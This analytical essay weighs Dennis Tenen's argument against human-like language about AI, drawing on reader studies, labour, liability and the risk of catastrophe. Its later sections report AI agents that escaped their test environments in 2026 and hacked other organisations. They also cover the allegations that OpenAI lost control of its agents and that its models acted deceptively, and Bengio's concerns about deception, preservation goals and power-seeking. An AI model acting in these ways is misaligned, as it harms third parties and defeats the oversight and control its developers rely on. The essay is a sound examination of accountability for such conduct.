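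The score is only a rough guide to hype. One of the high-scoring examples Cheng and colleagues list begins "Large language models don't actually think", which is very close to Tenen's view.

Studies of whole news articles find that human-like descriptions of AI are less common than the headlines imply. Jo Mackiewicz, who searched a 20-billion-word collection of news for verbs such as "learns" and "understands", told News From The States that they occur with AI less often than earlier research and opinion pieces suggest. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, based on 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024, also found that human-like descriptions were present but not dominant.

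The experiments on readers are harder to reconcile with Tenen's critique. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of short descriptions of invented products. One description in each pair used words like "knows" or "decides" and the other avoided them. When asked which product they would trust for themselves, participants chose the one described in human-like terms 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times, a split of 51% to 49% that could easily be chance. The human-like wording seemed to increase trust in some products, such as recommendation systems, but not others. Some participants distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less harm.

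Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, with 815 Americans in the final sample. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. Participants read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions on topics including job losses, human control and responsibility for harm caused by AI. When results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

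A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Their opinion of its effect on society became clearly worse, so reading for less than an hour can change people's minds. The articles' claims seem to have mattered much more than whether the verbs were human-like.

The recommendation-system texts come close to testing Tenen's own proposal. The plain version removes human-like words and names the companies that use the systems to influence people, but it did not noticeably change how much responsibility readers assigned to developers or to the AI. The responsibility rankings may be hard to shift in one sitting, since the articles about danger also left the rankings of users and developers almost unchanged. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't detect what years of anthropomorphic language might do.

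For now, then, Tenen's case for careful wording is stronger on accuracy than on changing public opinion. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, Inie and her co-author Emily Bender still call for "deliberate rephrasing" for the sake of accuracy, though they concede that it may feel awkward at first. Tenen prefers the word "tool", but Glessmer (2026) has decided to say "AI products" instead, because companies sell these systems for profit.

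### "Computers love to read"

Tenen wants readers to be suspicious of metaphors that treat machines as people, but he uses several on the first page of his book. It opens with the sentence "Computers love to read." Steve Donoghue calls this a lie in Open Letters Review. He objects that computers don't love anything and don't read in any sense a reader would recognise, and that Tenen, a former software engineer, must know this. Tenen continues in the same style in the TIME extract, writing that computers read "greedily" and that "the machine child went to school" while people were busy building railways and shopping online.

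Later in the book, Tenen writes that AI "thinks like a state", remembers like a family and understands like a corporation. Donoghue counts this among the book's few thought-provoking observations.

One could defend these as open metaphors that no one will take literally, and that describe a group of people rather than a lone mind. Tenen says this himself about the later passage, where he calls AI "a metaphor, a personification of a chorus". His first chapter is titled "Intelligence as metaphor", according to a library's catalogue record, which partly supports reading the opening line this way too. But he doesn't flag that line as a metaphor where it appears, and "love" doesn't suggest a collective. It reads more like a joke to get the book going. The joke is harmless, but it relies on readers to recognise without help that a human-like verb isn't literal, and Tenen argues that they often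 don't.

The comparison with a state is more useful. When people say that France decided to raise a tax, they know they can ask which ministers decided it. Tenen wants them to ask the same kind of question about AI. But the ministers made the tax decision themselves, while none of the people whose work went into a chatbot chooses the words it produces, and most of them don't know that they contributed.

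## If AI is collective labour, who answers for it, who is paid and what is there to fear?

Tenen counts all of these people, including those who never knew they were contributing, as part of AI. He told the Harvard Gazette that AI is "really a thinly veiled collective intelligence", a way for people to work together at a distance. He asked readers to imagine a writer with a private team of engineers who go to the library, check the sources and run every sentence through their filters. A grammar checker is a cheap version of that team. Thousands of people, many of them now dead, contributed to it over several centuries. In the *Team Human* interview, Tenen said that the makers of a dictionary are still "participating in whatever it is you are doing" when someone uses it to write an essay.

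The collective also includes the user. Tenen told the Gazette that people's own words go into training these systems, and he hopes that knowing this will make them feel they have a say in how AI develops. But contributing training data, such as old forum posts, doesn't give people any control over what an AI company does next.

In *What is AI?*, Anderson (2024) interviewed the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, whose theory is similar to Tenen's but less cheerful. Pasquinelli argues that all labour passes knowledge into machines. For example, companies used location records from taxi drivers' smartphones to automate the organisation of driving work, and algorithms now direct the drivers. Tenen often calls AI a collaboration, which suggests that everyone agreed to take part. His other phrase, "collective labour", is more accurate because people can contribute labour without having agreed to how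 others use it.

### What "the filter did it" hides

Tenen told the Gazette that crediting the technology hides two things, one of which is unpleasant work. Facebook's filters keep violent images away from users, but people trained those filters by looking at such images all day. Broadly, moderators label many posts as acceptable or not, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its labels mostly match theirs. Users who credit the filter are therefore crediting a statistical imitation of the moderators' judgement.

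Companies often send this work to places such as South Asia or Moldova, where Tenen comes from, and he says both the effort and the trauma stay out of sight. Anderson recalled reports that American moderators had won a settlement to help with their mental health, while those in India and the Philippines had received little or no support. Tenen's point about language matters in practice because people are unlikely to demand better conditions for workers they don't know exist.

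Anthropomorphic language also hides the chain of responsibility. Tenen's example is a self-driving car that kills someone. If people say that the car did it, they may not ask whether the driver, an engineer or the company was negligent, or whether the road was at fault. The answer affects what should happen next. Punishing a driver who was watching a film would not fix software that fails to recognise pedestrians at dusk, and fixing the software would not help at a junction where nobody can see the signs.

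Tenen treats the two omissions as parts of one problem, but credit can go to everyone who contributed, while blame should mostly go to people who could have prevented the harm. Noah Webster may deserve a little credit for a chatbot's good sentence, yet nobody would hold him responsible for a libellous one. A long list of contributors can help a company avoid blame, because each person's share looks too small to matter. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Tenen's account draws attention to all these contributors, but it needs a further rule for deciding which of them must answer for a harm.

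### California and the driverless cars

California already has such a rule for driverless cars, under which the company with the permit answers for them. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, from operating or testing its cars on freeways without a driver. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction on November 5, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it temporarily restricted its freeway service in other markets. The department had already imposed restrictions and corrective actions after similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to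 Public Safety’* (2026).

None of the cars had a driver to blame, and the department did not have to identify a careless engineer or a badly marked closure before it acted. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Tenen would want this outcome, although the department reached it without the untangling of responsibility he recommends. To charge somebody after a death, a prosecutor would still have to work out who was responsible.

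Human-like language did not prevent the company from being held responsible either. The Associated Press wrote that a car could be seen "trying to bypass" the patrol vehicles, and the ban still applied to Waymo. Under state rules from April 2026, emergency officials can have a company direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes the department's warning that vehicles "that violate this restriction" may face restrictions on their permits. Taken literally, the car breaks the rule and holds the permit, but everyone involved knows that the company holds the permit.

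### Agents that left their test environments

AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, are a harder case for Tenen. In summer 2026, agents at two companies got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

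The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, asked both companies for information. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents that began in internal tests. If the companies escape a fine because of that exemption, which legislators wrote, more careful language about AI would not have closed it.

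California has gone further and sued OpenAI. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports the state's allegations that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight, deceived the public and obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It added that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

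So regulators are focusing on the companies rather than the software, as Tenen recommends, but they also describe the software as acting. California writes in its complaint that OpenAI's models can take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states want accountability from the company, but the model is also the subject of its sentence about unauthorised access.

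These sentences are hard to rewrite in Tenen's way. "OpenAI's engineers hacked Hugging Face" would accuse people of a deliberate crime that nobody alleges. A fair sentence, such as "OpenAI's engineers ran a test in which their software broke into Hugging Face", names the people but still makes the software the subject of a verb, as with Claude's counterexample.

In an adult, the two sides of agency, acting and answering for it, normally go together, which may be why Tenen suspects that anyone who says a machine acts is excusing its makers. But when a dog bites someone, the owner is liable, and no one thinks that saying "the dog bit him" excuses the owner. California similarly argues that OpenAI should have taken more care *because* its models behave unpredictably, so describing what the models did strengthens the case against the company.

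Tenen's suspicion is still useful when a company describes its own conduct. In its statement, OpenAI refers to "misaligned model activity", meaning behaviour that the model's makers did not intend. The phrase mentions the model but not the people who decided which safeguards the test would have, and California is suing over those decisions.

### Who gets paid

Tenen accepts that automation costs people money. Shepherd Express quotes him as writing that "work that can be automated loses its economic value", and he gives the example of shoemakers who lost their jobs to machines. He also argues that automation makes goods available to more people, and that "today's scribes and scholars can challenge themselves with more creative tasks". The reviewer replies, "Great, but who will pay them a living wage?" Szalai also worries that an ever smaller share of people will get to do the challenging work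 while the professions around them collapse.

Tenen comes closest to an answer in a comparison with photography, which he offered when speaking to Gurung. When phones acquired good cameras, people expected professional photographers to disappear, but he says that photographers do as well as ever and now fly drones and use sophisticated editing tools. He gives no figures. Even if he is right about those who stayed in the profession, we learn little about those who left it, or about whether anyone still pays for the simpler jobs on which beginners used to learn.

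He also told Gurung that the writer of the future will resemble a film director, who hires a team and orchestrates its work. But a film crew gets wages and a place in the credits. By Tenen's own account, a chatbot's crew is the people whose writing it draws on, and most of them get neither. The writer who directs the chatbot pays a subscription to a technology company instead.

The same gap appears when Tenen compares cultural goods to the coat in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. In his 2026 interview, he recalls how Smith traced the coat back through all the people who helped to make it. Tenen thinks that books and other cultural goods have similarly long supply chains. But Smith's shepherd worked for a living, and part of the coat's price paid for the wool. Most people whose posts and articles ended up in training data were paid nothing for that use.

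*There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports that Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist widely called the father of virtual reality, compares a language model to Wikipedia, except that the contributions were far less voluntary and the contributors are far less visible. He says that anyone who opens the supposed black box will find only people, in the form of the data they made and the work they did. He and Tenen agree up to this point. Lanier also wants people to be paid for their data, and he thinks this would be possible in an economy where their contributions were acknowledged. He calls this idea data dignity.

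Working out how much to pay each person would be difficult. Training adjusts billions of numbers shared across all the texts, so engineers can't isolate the part that came from a particular blog post and price it. An equal split would be simpler but might pay each person very little. If AI companies set aside $1 billion a year for 100 million contributors, each would get $10. Payments based on use might give a successful novelist far more, but somebody would first have to measure how much each novel contributed to each answer. Companies could more easily negotiate licences with publishers, but this would mainly help people whose work already has a publisher.

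Tenen favours public access over individual payment. He argues that AI is an interface to knowledge that belongs to everyone, and that it "is, and must remain, a global public good". This fits his view of history, since nobody can pay eighteenth-century lexicographers, and a resource that all of humanity built has no obvious private owner. He cites Wikipedia and the free operating system Linux as evidence that open resources can exist alongside corporate ones.

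Tenen's claim that AI is a public good conflicts with what he sees in his own classroom. One of his students uses the free version of ChatGPT, another pays $20 a month and a third pays $200. They produce different work, he says, "and it's not fair". The third student spends $2,400 a year, which is not how people usually pay for a public good. Tenen points out that wealthier students have always had advantages such as private tutors. He now assigns essays to teams, and students complain that one person may do all the work while another is lazy. Calling the essay collective doesn't settle who deserves the mark, and his account of AI as collective labour raises the same problem on a larger scale.

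Public ownership would help the student with the free version, but it wouldn't answer Szalai or the Shepherd Express reviewer. If everyone had free access to an excellent writing program, translators and copywriters might find it even harder to charge for their work. Lanier's proposal would pay them directly, though perhaps very little. A government could combine the two by taxing AI companies to fund both public systems and support for people who lose work, but Tenen does not go into that detail.

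### "Neither save us nor destroy us"

Tenen worries less about catastrophe than about labour. He told the Gazette that "technology will neither save us nor destroy us", and that knowing the history of AI can make people less anxious. He told Gurung that AI is not "an existential threat" but the product of collective work over a long history.

That answer treats two things as alternatives when both can be true. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, which used decades of published physics to build the first atomic bombs. The bomb was a product of collective human labour, and that made it no safer. Knowing that people made something helps identify who should answer for it, but doesn't show that it is safe or that its makers can control it.

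Tenen's work contains a better argument. Glasberg summarises his view as a warning not to mistake AI for a magical genie capable of "self-directed thought or action". If AI does only what people direct it to do, any danger comes from the people. The escaped agents are evidence that AI can do more than it is directed to do. On California's account, they were completing tasks that OpenAI had assigned, so they had no purposes of their own, but they pursued those tasks in ways that the company had not authorised and failed to stop. A system can be dangerous because it follows an instruction by means that its makers would have forbidden.

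Tenen partly concedes this in his book, writing in a passage quoted by Szalai that individual AIs pose a real danger "given the ability to aggregate power in the pursuit of a goal". Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any goal, so many researchers who fear a catastrophe argue that a capable system might try to gain them whatever its task. Tenen's concession is hard to reconcile with his assurance that technology won't destroy us. It also describes a machine as pursuing a goal, though the book tells readers to be suspicious of such language.

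Tenen, however, sees a greater danger in "our inability to hold technology makers responsible for their actions". He imagines somebody who wants to strap a jet engine to a car and test it in a crowded city. His advice, "Don't do that," is easy to follow because anyone can foresee what would happen. AI companies run tests partly because they can't foresee what a new model will do, and in 2026 some of those tests caused harm.

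The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has used a different car analogy. In a blog post quoted by the World Economic Forum, he compared AI development to driving up a mountain road in fog, in the hope of a prize at the top. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, he said several concerns "were only theoretical until this year". He said some leading systems had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and recognising the situation they are in.

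Bengio also draws nearly the opposite conclusion from AI's human origins. In a 2025 interview described in The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, he argued that systems trained on human language and behaviour could develop "preservation goals" and compete with people. Human writing contains many examples of people trying to preserve themselves, sometimes by lying and scheming, and a program that learns to continue such writing may pick up those patterns. If so, AI is dangerous partly because it is "irreducibly human".

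The 2026 escapes support only some of this. They show that two leading companies could not reliably confine systems they had built, which refutes the idea that people can control whatever they make. But an agent may leave a test environment simply because that helps with its task, so the escapes don't show that the agents wanted to survive. Ending humanity would also take far more than hacking a few organisations. Bengio's forecast depends on future systems being far more capable and on nobody having found a way to control them by then. Neither is certain, but Tenen's history of zodiac charts and plot wheels gives no reason to rule either out.

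Bengio's proposed solution is surprisingly close to Tenen's picture of AI. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build "non-agentic" AI, roughly systems that answer questions without pursuing goals. Tenen talks as if AI were already like that, while Bengio thinks such AI has yet to be invented. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in April 2026, critics doubt that his approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory and fear that it could arrive too late to matter.

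The two men also agree that much of the trouble starts with companies. In a 2026 talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, Bengio blamed "competition and greed for domination", and said that even well-meaning companies feel they must race to survive. He therefore wants democratically made rules that bind all of them. Tenen's demand that makers take responsibility would support such rules, but punishing one company after an accident would leave its rivals under the same pressure. Punishment would also come too late for the worst outcome Bengio describes, human extinction, because no one would be left to impose it.
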